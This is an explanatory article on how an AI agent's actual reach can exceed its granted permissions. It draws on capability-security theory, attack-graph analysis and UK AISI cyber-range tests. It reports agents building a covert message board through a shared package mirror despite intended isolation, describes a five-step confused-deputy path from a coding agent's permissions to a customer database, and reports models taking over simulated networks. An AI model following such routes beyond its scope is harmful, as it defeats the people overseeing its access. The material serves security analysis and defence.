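# The gap between the permissions an AI agent is granted and what it can reach

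## What is the difference between a permission and what an agent can reach?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. To post these messages, the agents needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

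Access rules allow or forbid particular actions, but a program can sometimes use the allowed actions to bring about much more than the rules describe. Computer scientists described this gap in ordinary software decades ago. It has become more pressing with AI agents because an agent works out its own steps instead of following a sequence a programmer wrote.

### What an agent is and where its permissions come from

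*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that combines a large language model with tools, credentials and an objective, and chooses its own actions to pursue that objective. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US standards agency NIST, adds that agents make decisions and act with limited human supervision. The language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text, and it only produces text. When that text contains a request to use a tool, such as to read a file, the software around the model carries out the request and feeds the result back, and the model produces the next step. The cycle repeats until the task ends or someone stops it.

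A permission is an action that the access rules explicitly allow an agent to take. Those rules are rarely all kept in one place. Some are attached to accounts. For example, an agent that logs in to the company's mail system gets whatever rights the administrator gave that account. To log in, the agent presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves an identity to a system. Anyone who has a working credential generally gets that identity's permissions.

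A developer also grants permissions by connecting the agent to tools, which are functions such as searching a database or sending a message, often through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Network rules determine which addresses the agent can contact. All of this may run inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the code inside it can affect.

OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes a real configuration in which each run had its own container, a sealed-off space for running programs, with tools that included a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately, and its rules varied by run. Some runs were to have no internet or tools, while others needed limited browsing. Packages came from an internal mirror so that the containers would not have to contact public collections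 directly, and the agents shared credentials for that mirror. In May 2026, two months before the July incident, agents used those credentials to build a first message board without exploiting any flaw. Each part of the configuration had a sensible purpose, but together they gave supposedly isolated agents a shared place to write.

### Scope, permission and reach

People often use "access" or "authority" for three different things. Scope is what the people in charge meant the agent to do, whether or not anything enforces it. Permission is what the access rules explicitly allow. Reach is everything the agent can in fact read, change or cause, directly or through other programs and people.

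Scope is the vaguest of the three, because people usually state it in ordinary language. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) contrasts such statements with role-based access control, the conventional method for software, which defines precisely what each role may do. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which leaves open how much the agent may spend, which airports are acceptable, whether it may buy a non-refundable ticket and who may see the traveller's identity documents.

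Suppose a sales manager types that instruction to an office agent. The agent can send mail from her account, book on the company's travel site and read the shared drive. She has in mind a standard train ticket to a meeting in Leeds. The agent could also use the travel site to buy a business-class flight to Sydney, so its permissions are wider than the scope. They are also too narrow for part of the task, because she assumes the agent will file her expense claim afterwards and the finance system doesn't accept its login.

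An agent's reach can also be wider or narrower than its permissions. The agent can't file the claim itself, but it can write to a clerk in finance from the manager's address, and the clerk may well file it. The clerk might also send a colleague's salary details if the agent asks for them. The agent does have permission to cancel bookings, but it can't cancel this one because the airline only takes cancellations by telephone and the agent has no phone.

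A role in a prompt steers an agent's behaviour but doesn't enforce a limit on what it can do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a general-purpose model instructed to act as a research analyst, which may still be able to construct a trading order and request its execution. An agent's tools also don't determine what it is permitted to do. It may be technically able to put together a valid request to a broker even though the rules forbid it to place the order.

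Even a setting that enforces a restriction can fail to prevent what its name suggests it will. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder or reading a file of credentials, and determined which were possible under 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode. OpenCode's planning mode bars the main agent from ordinary file editing, but it allowed the same 537 outcomes as the building mode because the agent could still change files by another route. Gemini CLI's planning mode also closes off most of the alternative routes, and it allowed 76 outcomes, compared with 552 in the other modes.

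Codex's "Full Access" setting made all 599 outcomes possible, but the more cautious settings already made 597 possible. The share of outcomes that the agent could bring about alone rose from 53% to 100%; under the cautious settings, the rest needed approval from a person or a second model. An agent's reach under those settings therefore depends partly on how carefully the approver reads. These figures are good evidence that a setting's label is a poor guide to reach, although they count what each configuration makes possible, not how often agents do it, and a different list of outcomes would give different totals.

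### Permission and authority

The standard account of this distinction comes from Miller and Shapiro's 2003 paper *Paradigm Regained*, which separates permission from what it calls authority. A program's permissions determine what it may do to the objects it can access directly. Its authority covers the effects it can cause, either directly through those permissions or indirectly through permitted interactions with other programs.

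*Robust Composition*, Miller's 2006 doctoral thesis, explains the difference using two programs, Alice and Bob, and a protected system file. Alice has permission to write to the file. Bob doesn't, but he has permission to talk to Alice, and she writes any text he asks her to into the file. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file without having permission, and nobody has broken a rule.

Bob's authority depends on both the arrangement of permissions and Alice's behavior. If Alice starts checking Bob's requests, his authority shrinks even though no permissions change. An administrator who looks only at Bob's entry in the access list will miss this. Miller therefore considers a check of current permissions trivial to perform but unsafe to rely on. He defined permission and authority informally; Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal definitions in *Permission and Authority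 Revisited* (2016).

Miller and Shapiro also observe that permission depends on the frame of reference, while authority does not. A computer system has layers, and an action that one layer forbids may be permitted in the layer below. In OpenCode's planning mode, for example, the agent's own settings turn off file editing, but the operating system underneath still permits the agent's process to change the file. The agent can therefore change the file, although it has permission in only one of the two layers.

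Their best-known illustration is the card game Solitaire. The game needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game. On the systems of 2003, it ran with all the player's authority, so it could have searched the player's email and sold the interesting parts without breaking any of the system's rules. Solitaire didn't do this because its code contained no such steps. For most software, the fixed code provides much of the protection, because excess authority does no harm unless an attacker takes over the program or its author is malicious. An agent instead composes new sequences of actions for each task, and some may use authority that nobody had noticed it had.

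An agent's reach is broader in one respect than what Miller and Shapiro call authority, because it includes what the agent can do when the system's rules fail, for instance because of a software flaw. Their analysis covers only effects that occur under the system's overt rules. It sets aside hidden communication channels and assumes that the system enforces its rules correctly.

Even in the strict model, though, what a program can reach depends partly on its skill. Miller notes that knowledge, not permission, limits access to plain data, so a program that can work out someone's private key can have it. Working out a well-made key is infeasible in practice, which is why people rely on keys, but that limit depends on what a program can compute, which an administrator doesn't set.

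### Least privilege

The usual remedy for excess permissions is the principle of least privilege, the rule that each program or user gets only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of this principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They favored it mainly because it limits damage. A program with few privileges can do little harm through an accident or error, and when someone misuses a privilege, there are fewer programs to audit.

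Miller and Shapiro noted that the principle of least privilege could mean least permission or least authority, and they thought the difference was enormous. They compared two ways of copying a file. In the first, the user gives the copying program the names of two files. Since the user might name any file, the program must be able to open every file the user can open. In the second, the system opens the two files beforehand and gives the program access to only those. Both ways produce the same copy. An agent that works under an employee's login is like the first program, because it can open every file the employee can open.

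Least privilege is still the official advice for agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes it the first principle for autonomous agents and calls for limits that change with the task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the example of an agent summarising the open issues of one software project, which needs two read-only tools on that project. But the paper also reports an earlier finding that agents often pick a more powerful tool than the job requires. Over 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents did so more than 30% of the time.

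Nobody can list in advance what an agent will need, which is part of the difficulty. A payroll program performs the same operations every month, but an agent's operations depend on what it finds as it works. Booth and colleagues ask the industry, as an open question, how to establish least privilege when the required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

The other part is the ambiguity that Miller and Shapiro pointed out. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that cannot open sensitive data but can approve another program's request to open it. A reviewer who checks permissions one at a time may find each one harmless and still approve a dangerous combination. Cutting an agent's permissions to the minimum helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent can reach only the minimum.

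### How reach comes to exceed permission

An agent's starting point is its foothold, the first account or machine from which it acts. From there, its reach can extend past its permissions by four routes:

- In privilege escalation, the agent gains higher rights on a system than those it first held.
- In lateral movement, it goes from one compromised machine or account to others on the same network.
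- It can persuade people to grant access or act for it, which security specialists call social engineering when it involves deception or pressure.
- It can combine tools, so that several actions, each harmless and permitted, add up to a result that nobody meant to allow.

Real cases mix these. The first, privilege escalation, is the most familiar to security agencies. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK named it among the risks of AI agents in joint guidance published in May. Escalation often relies on a software flaw. The flaw is called a zero-day if someone exploits it before the software's maker knows about it, when no fix is available yet.

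An agent can also gain reach through other programs without any such flaw. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it, because that person led it to. Hardy introduced the term in *The Confused Deputy*, basing it on events at a company that rented out computer time. An agent may exploit a confused deputy, or become one through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. That person can then use the agent's permissions without holding any credential.

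There is reason to expect a more capable agent to reach further with the same permissions, and experiments can test this. Finding a zero-day, writing a convincing message and noticing that a package store can carry notes all take skill. But some excess reach takes almost no skill. A login that opens the whole shared drive gives a weak model the same access as a strong one, and greater ability doesn't help where no path exists.

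A fair test gives different models the same foothold, tools and network rules and compares how far each one gets. Much of the evidence comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks. Comparisons are rarely fully fair, because a newer model may also have more computing time, more attempts or better software around it. Reach includes what an agent could do but doesn't, so an agent that could open the payroll file but leaves it alone has the same reach as one that opens it. A model that stays within its scope in a test may therefore still be able to go well beyond it.

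## Can reach be worked out from a list of permissions?

An agent's own list of permissions isn't enough to work out its reach, because reach depends partly on other programs and people. An analyst who has everyone's permissions, and the rules for changing them, can calculate much more. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied how much can be calculated this way.

### The access matrix and the safety question

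The usual starting point is a table called the access matrix. It has a row for each subject (anything that can act, such as a user or a running program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects have columns too, because one program can hold rights over another. Each cell lists the rights that the row's subject holds over the column's object, so a row is one subject's list of permissions.

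Permissions change over time. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents this by adding commands to the matrix. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, makes a fixed series of changes, such as entering a right in a cell or creating a new object. In one example, a process called Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and so becomes their owner. Owners may confer rights, and Sam gives another process, Joe, the right to execute Code and read Data. Joe's row was empty at the start, so predicting these permissions would have required Sam's row and the list of commands.

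Harrison and colleagues then asked whether any sequence of commands, run from a given starting matrix, could enter a particular right in a cell that didn't contain it before. They called this the safety question.

If owners are counted, the answer to whether a right can spread is always yes, because an owner can give it away. "Protection in Operating Systems" therefore advises removing from the matrix, the table of who holds which rights, any subject that the person asking trusts not to pass the right on. This is sensible, but it means that someone has to judge how those subjects will behave before doing the calculation. If an administrator removes the help desk's account because its staff are reliable, the result won't cover the case where someone tricks them into passing the right on.

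### Why no general procedure exists

Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is undecidable, meaning no procedure can answer it correctly for every system. They proved this by showing that access rights can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to fixed rules. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever enter its final state.

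The imitation uses one subject for each cell of the tape. Each subject owns the next one along, which keeps the cells in order. Each subject also holds a right over itself that represents the symbol in its cell, and the subject for the cell being read holds another that represents the machine's current state. Each rule of the machine has a command that deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. At most one command applies at any moment, so the matrix follows the machine step by step, and the right that represents the final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. A procedure that could always answer the safety question could therefore also determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

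The original question was whether a right can leak to any cell. For an agent, the more useful question is whether a particular agent can ever get a particular right to a particular file. Tripunitara and Li proved in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that this question is undecidable too. They also found two errors in the 1976 paper, though its main result stands.

The 1976 result means that some sets of rules make it impossible to calculate safety. Miller and Shapiro complain that people often take it to mean that nobody can ever calculate safety, and they count at least three protection systems for which the calculation is possible. Harrison and colleagues themselves said that their result should not discourage people from proving particular systems safe.

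Real computers also have limited storage, so they can't create subjects forever, which makes the question decidable in principle. But even when nothing new can be created, the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and the known methods for such problems can take exponentially long.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of agent authorization, applies a similar argument to agents themselves. An agent with memory and tools can in principle carry out any computation, so predicting, for any input, whether it will take a given sensitive action is equivalent to the Turing machine problem. The survey concludes that nobody can quantify the risk in advance, but this goes too far, because an analyst can work out an agent's reach without predicting what it will do. She can assume that it will take any available action and ask where that could lead.

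### A model that gives quick answers

If the trouble comes from allowing arbitrary commands, one remedy is to fix the set of commands. *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (Jones, Lipton and Snyder, 1976) and *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) did this in what became known as the take-grant model. The matrix becomes a graph in which each subject or object is a node, and an arrow from one node to another is labelled with the rights the first holds over the second. The "take" right lets a subject acquire rights that the other node holds, and the "grant" right lets it give its own rights to the other node. The only other rules let subjects create new nodes and remove rights.

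Rights travel further under these rules than one might expect. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, work through a case in which A can grant rights to C, and C holds a right over B that A wants. The arrow seems to allow only gifts from A to C, but A can get the right in four steps:

1. A creates a new object, D, with take and grant rights over it.
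2. A gives C the right to grant things to D.
3. C grants D its right over B.
4. A takes that right from D.

In a graph made up only of subjects, A can therefore get a right exactly when a chain of take or grant arrows, pointing in either direction, connects A to a subject that holds it. Graphs that also contain objects need extra conditions, because objects can't act. In both cases, a computer can find the answer by searching the graph, in time proportional to the graph's size.

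This speed depends on two simplifying assumptions. The test assumes that the system follows exactly these rules, which few real systems do, and that every subject cooperates, including C. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, relaxed the second assumption by asking whether someone can acquire a right when its owners refuse to grant it. He still let the owners take part in other ways, since they could be duped into helping. He also showed how to find the smallest number of subjects who must act for a right to move. Bishop and Snyder suggested using this number as a rough guide to how likely the transfer is, because more collaborators are harder to recruit.

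### Attack graphs and effective permissions

Take-grant analysis covers only moves that the rules permit. Security testers also need to account for software flaws, stolen credentials and careless configuration, so they use attack graphs. In the simplest kind, the nodes are accounts and machines, and an edge is any way of getting from one to another. The agent can reach a node if a path of edges leads there from the account or machine where it starts.

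In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing use a more detailed kind of attack graph, in which each node represents the state of the whole network. An edge is a step by the intruder, with preconditions that must be true before it and effects that are true afterwards. Their example has two computers behind a firewall, a monitoring system that detects some kinds of attack, and four types of attack step. The intruder starts on one outside machine and wants administrator rights on the computer that holds a database. Software searches the model for every sequence of steps that gives the intruder those rights and discards states from which the intruder cannot get them.

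People used to draw these graphs by hand, which *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* calls impractical beyond a hundred nodes. The detailed kind grows very fast even when a computer generates it, because twenty yes-or-no facts about a network allow about a million combinations. The simpler graph of accounts and machines avoids this growth and works well as long as an intruder never has to give up one foothold to gain another.

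Administrators use the simple kind of graph to compute effective permissions, which are everything an account can come to do by following the edges that lead from it. BloodHound, a well-known tool, maps the users, groups and computers in a company directory and the rights between them. A user may belong to a group inside another group that administers a server, and no single directory entry shows that the user can reach the server this way. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) sums up the question such a map can answer as "who is effectively enterprise admin?" The answer may include many more accounts than the official list of administrators.

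The same method works for cloud accounts, where many edges come from permission to act as another identity or to start a program that runs under one. Such a permission can look minor on a list and still let its holder do everything the other identity is permitted to do.

Researchers have also begun to draw such graphs for AI agents. *ATAG* (2025) applies them to applications built from several agents. An attack on such an application typically starts at an agent that handles outside material and moves through other vulnerable agents, with each step achieving what the next one requires. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* cautions that when a graph contains only permissions, an edge between two of them may not be a usable path unless somebody can identify an actual way for one program's output to become another's input.

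### A worked example

Suppose a software company gives a coding agent three permissions: to read the project's source code, to write jobs to a build queue, and to read the folder of build results. A build program reads the queue and turns the code into a finished product. Unlike the agent, this program is allowed to read a store of credentials. One of those credentials is for the account that updates the company's live service, and that account can change the customer database.

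Nothing on the agent's list mentions credentials or customers. The path to the database has five steps:

| Step | What makes it possible | On the agent's list? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent puts a job in the queue | Its permission to write there | Yes |
| The build program carries out the job | The program runs whatever jobs it finds | No |
| The build program reads the credential | Its own permission to read the store | No |
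| The credential reaches the agent through the results folder | The program may write there and the agent may read | Only the reading |
| The agent logs in with the credential and changes the database | The other account's permissions | No |

No step requires a software flaw. The build program simply acts as a confused deputy.

The safety question does not cover part of this path. The agent can never acquire the right to read the credential store, because no command enters that right in the agent's row, but it still gets a copy of the credential. Miller and Shapiro adapted their distinction between permission and authority from Bishop and Snyder, who were considering this kind of case. Bishop and Snyder added rules for passing on copies, for instance through a shared mailbox, to the take-grant model and showed that the test remains just as fast.

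Unlike a copy of an ordinary file, a copy of a credential gives the agent the permissions in another row of the matrix once the agent logs in with it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping two graphs, one for delegated authority and one for where information comes from and can go, and consulting both before each use of a tool. Neither graph alone contains the whole path here, because the authority graph has no edge from the agent to the credential, and the information graph doesn't show what the credential permits.

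Suppose the company now makes the build program refuse any job that a reviewer hasn't approved. The second step then needs another participant. Chen and colleagues account for this by finding the smallest groups of participants who can together bring about an outcome, and they do this for each outcome. In Gemini CLI's default mode, 473 of the 552 possible outcomes needed the user's confirmation. Adding a second model as a reviewer left all 552 possible, but all except 11 needed that model's participation too.

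Taking away the agent's permission to read build results would cut the path in the table, but it might not protect the database. If the network lets the build program contact the live service, a job could have the program use the credential without the agent seeing it. So an administrator who removes one edge has to search the graph again for other paths.

### Adding the chance of success

So far each edge has been either present or absent, so the graph is the same for every agent. An agent's capability can be represented as its chance of successfully following each edge. Even the permitted first step can fail, for instance if the agent writes a job that the build program can't process.

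If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing all five is p⁵. The chance of completing all five at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p⁵)¹⁰.

| Chance of success at each step | Whole path, one attempt | At least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 98% |
| 0.95 | 77% | over 99.9% |

These numbers are illustrative, but a five-step path is realistic, and at least one real cloud system has turned out to contain one. An agent with a 0.8 chance of success at each step, rather than 0.5, is only 1.6 times as reliable on a single step but about ten times as likely to finish the path. An administrator who saw the weaker agent fail nearly every time might conclude that no agent could finish the path, and then give the same permissions to the stronger one.

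The figures for ten attempts are too high for most real cases, because failures are correlated. If an agent fails because it doesn't understand how the build program works, it will probably fail for the same reason next time. In the extreme case, an agent with a 33% success rate always succeeds on a third of networks and never on the rest. Ten attempts on one network then give it the same 33% chance of success as one attempt, not 98%. Failed attempts can also set off alarms, and somebody may then shut the agent down.

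The calculation can also underestimate the agent's chance of success, because it assumes that a failed attempt sends the agent back to the start. The agent can often keep its progress and retry only the step that failed. If each try has a 0.5 chance of success and the agent gets three independent tries at each step, it gets past a given step 87.5% of the time and completes all five about 51% of the time. If it had to start over after each failure, three attempts at the whole path would give it only a 9% chance of success.

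Real estimates are hard to obtain. Jha and colleagues assign probabilities to the edges of their graphs and calculate how likely an intruder is to fail. Their method tolerates gaps in the data, but they note that the data may not exist for newly discovered flaws. For AI agents, a probability measured with one model may also be wrong for its successor.

### Edges missing from the graph

These analyses cover only the edges that somebody has entered in the graph. Jha and colleagues prove that their graphs are exhaustive, but only relative to the network model given to the software. *FAVA* (2026) uses a logic solver to check data flows and granted capabilities in an agent's permission graph, and one of its safety properties similarly holds only for information observed in the graph.

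The analyst's graph will have no edge for a software flaw that nobody has discovered, or for a clerk who would open a file for anyone who asked politely. An edge can also be missing when every permission involved is on record. For example, OpenAI's shared package store let agents leave messages for each other, but a graph of the isolation the company intended would have shown no connection between them. A more capable agent is therefore more likely to succeed in following the known edges, and it may also find edges the analyst didn't know about, which the arithmetic above doesn't cover.

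One reply is to assume, when drawing the graph, that any component may fail. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2010) used this idea to define a measure called k-zero day safety, where k is the number of different unknown flaws an intruder would need to reach a given target. In the worked example, k is zero for the customer database because the path needs no flaw. If an intruder had to defeat both a separate firewall and the finance system's own login program to reach that system, its k would be two.

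This gets around the objection that nobody can list unknown flaws, because the analyst only has to count how many an attacker would need. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues argue in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that a higher k means more security because one attacker is unlikely to have many different unknown flaws available at once that all work on the same network. That reasoning is weaker against an agent that is good at finding flaws. The finance system's k would still be two, but finding two flaws would no longer be much of an obstacle.

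The calculation can also become unmanageable on large networks. Albanese and colleagues point out that finding the exact value of k is intractable and that the original method needs a complete attack graph before it can start.

The more serious problem is that a fully conservative graph rules out very little. Miller and Shapiro describe the result of such an analysis as either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". The fewer components the analyst trusts, the more answers become "maybe". If the analyst assumes that any employee might be persuaded to do anything, then an agent with a mail account can reach everything that any employee can reach, and in most companies the employees can between them reach everything.

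Miller and Shapiro argue that treating every program as hostile has also led researchers to declare useful protections impossible, because the researchers' analyses ignored programs that limit access. For example, if a graph assumes that the build program may fail to refuse unapproved jobs, it shows the same reach for that program as for the version that runs everything, so the company has no reason to prefer the one that refuses. In practice, an analyst has to decide which programs and people to trust, and any defence built on the graph depends on how sound those decisions are.

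## Do more capable models get further from the same starting access?

In published tests, more capable models get further from the same starting access, at least when they are told to attack and nobody tries to stop them. The clearest figures come from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which started a series of models from the same position in a simulated company network, where a full takeover takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average. By May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 6 of 10 attempts, though it also had a larger budget.

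### What a cyber range holds constant

An attack graph shows which paths exist, but researchers have to run an agent to find out how often it reaches the end of one. Two models are hard to compare fairly on a real company's network because staff install updates and change passwords between tests, and the first agent may leave traces that help or hinder the second. On a cyber range, researchers can restore the network to the same state before every attempt and change only the model, so differences in permissions can't explain why one model gets further than another.

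AISI's first two ranges date from before the spring of 2026. One, "The Last Ones", is the company network. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of a network), and the agent starts without credentials. The agent is already connected to the network, because the range represents an attack in which somebody has got that far. It is permitted to do little more than use its own machine and send traffic to the others, so nearly all the access it gains afterwards goes beyond its permissions. The other range, "Cooling Tower", represents a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which is a computer system that runs physical equipment.

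For each model, AISI averages the number of steps completed per attempt and counts the attempts that reached the end. No model finished either range before April 2026, so counting only complete takeovers would have scored every earlier model at zero and hidden most of the improvement.

The steps aren't equally hard, though, so the share of steps completed can overstate the share of the work done. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, reports that the best single run up to February 2026 completed 22 of the 32 steps. Those 22 would take a human expert roughly 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. The remaining ten would therefore take about eight hours, or 48 minutes each, compared with about 16 minutes for each completed step.

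AISI has published two estimates of how long the 32-step attack would take a human expert. Its paper estimates 14 hours, but its April 2026 post, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, estimates 20 hours and doesn't explain the difference. By either estimate, the attack would take a specialist about two days of work. The step counts don't depend on either figure.

### Scores on the first two ranges

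The paper compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, at fixed token budgets. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, often short words or parts of longer ones, so the budget limits how much an agent can do before the test ends. With 10 million tokens, each generation of models did better than the one before it. The average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This is the cleanest comparison on the range because both the network and the budget were the same.

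Later tests allowed up to 100 million tokens:

| Model | Token budget | Result on the company network |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 100 million | 22 steps on average; finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
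| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 100 million | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |

The last two results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. In an earlier AISI report, GPT-5.5 completed only 2 of 10 attempts, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A difference of one attempt means very little at this sample size, and even Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur more than a third of the time.

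The results on the industrial range are better evidence that the later version was stronger. The best models up to February 2026 completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and no run got past the third. The first version of Mythos Preview couldn't finish the range either, but the later version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI cautions that the first version's failure doesn't show it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the part of the network with office computers and had little chance to try.

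Small differences in skill can also lead to large differences in reach, as the multiplied odds of a multi-step path would suggest. AISI has a separate suite of 95 short tasks that each test one skill. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time, Mythos Preview 68.6% and the older GPT-5.4 52.4%. Yet GPT-5.4 never finished the company network in ten attempts, while the other two did so several times. The short tasks differ from the steps on the range, though, so one result can't be calculated from the other.

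AISI also uses its short tasks to measure how fast models are improving. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. It found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above even the faster trend. AISI couldn't tell whether they were the start of a new trend or a one-off jump, partly because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more and the new models solved nearly all of them.

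Even if task length doubles only every 4.7 months, the slower of the two 2026 possibilities, it grows nearly sixfold in a year. A company that reviews its agents' access every January would by December be relying on a judgement about much weaker models.

### The effect of a larger token budget

The same model with the same permissions can get further if someone pays for more tokens. Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. Across the models in the paper, this tenfold increase produced gains of up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the agent.

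The relationship is log-linear, so multiplying the token budget by a given factor adds about the same number of steps each time. For Opus 4.6, a tenfold increase added about six steps, so a doubling would add a little under two. If the line continued, Opus 4.6 would need about a billion tokens to average the 22 steps that Mythos Preview averaged with 100 million. AISI hasn't tested that budget, and the later steps are harder, so a billion is probably an underestimate, and the newer model's advantage was equivalent to at least a tenfold increase in budget.

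AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits, and it expected their scores to keep rising past 100 million tokens. In AISI's chart, the curves for older models such as GPT-4o flatten early, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. A weak agent soon runs out of useful things to try, while a stronger one can use the extra tokens to recover from a failed attempt and look for another way in.

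The same article describes tests by XBOW, a company that sells AI agents for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses). XBOW found that a GPT-5.5 agent given more time often matched or beat Mythos Preview at a lower cost. It also found that taking away Mythos Preview's access to the running system hurt its results more than taking away the source code, even when the flaw lay entirely in the code. XBOW measured how well the model found flaws, not how far it got through a network, but the result suggests that permission to read sensitive code does not always matter more than permission to send requests to a live program.

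A statement about what an agent can reach is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the agent's budget. One person may leave the agent's permissions unchanged for a year while another raises the limit on its running time tenfold.

### A harder network with no planted route

By the middle of 2026, The Last Ones had become so easy that it no longer separated the best models. It was also limited as evidence about reach because AISI had built a path into the network, so the models only had to find and follow edges that the designers already knew about.

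AISI's next test, Zero Energy, gave agents no set path to follow. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes its defences, which include single sign-on, a separate workstation for administrators and software that monitors each machine for malicious activity. Each agent started on one machine with network access and no account on the company's systems. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research division's computers and gave it no further guidance.

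AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and a fault in AISI's equipment cut short a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected Zero Energy to last much longer, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

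From the same starting access, GPT-5.6 Sol never reached the goal and models a few months newer always did, a much sharper contrast than any on the older ranges. AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so its failures don't prove that it could never reach the goal.

Both Astra models reached the maximum success rate, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. The typical GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73 million tokens. At that run's price per token, the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed on The Last Ones would cost about $230, which most organisations and most criminals could afford. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

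The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Zero Energy's designers had tried to leave no path to the research division, so an attack graph they drew would have shown none. The models found one anyway, which is direct evidence that a more capable agent can discover edges missing from the analyst's graph, as well as follow known ones more reliably.

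Part of the explanation is that AISI misconfigured the network, which let the agents contact internal systems they should have had to break into first. They still had no credentials, but they were effectively starting from inside the company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version of the range will test outside and inside starts separately. The error weakens the result as evidence about breaking into a company from the internet. It affects the comparison between models less, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. The error is also a small example of the gap between granted and actual access, because specialists in AI security designed the agents' starting access, had experts review the network, and still gave the agents more access than they intended.

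Zero Energy is easier than a real network in other ways too. One built-in Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The network is small and has no cloud services or real users, so the agents have less to search, but they also lack some of the routes that intruders use most often, such as persuading an employee to help.

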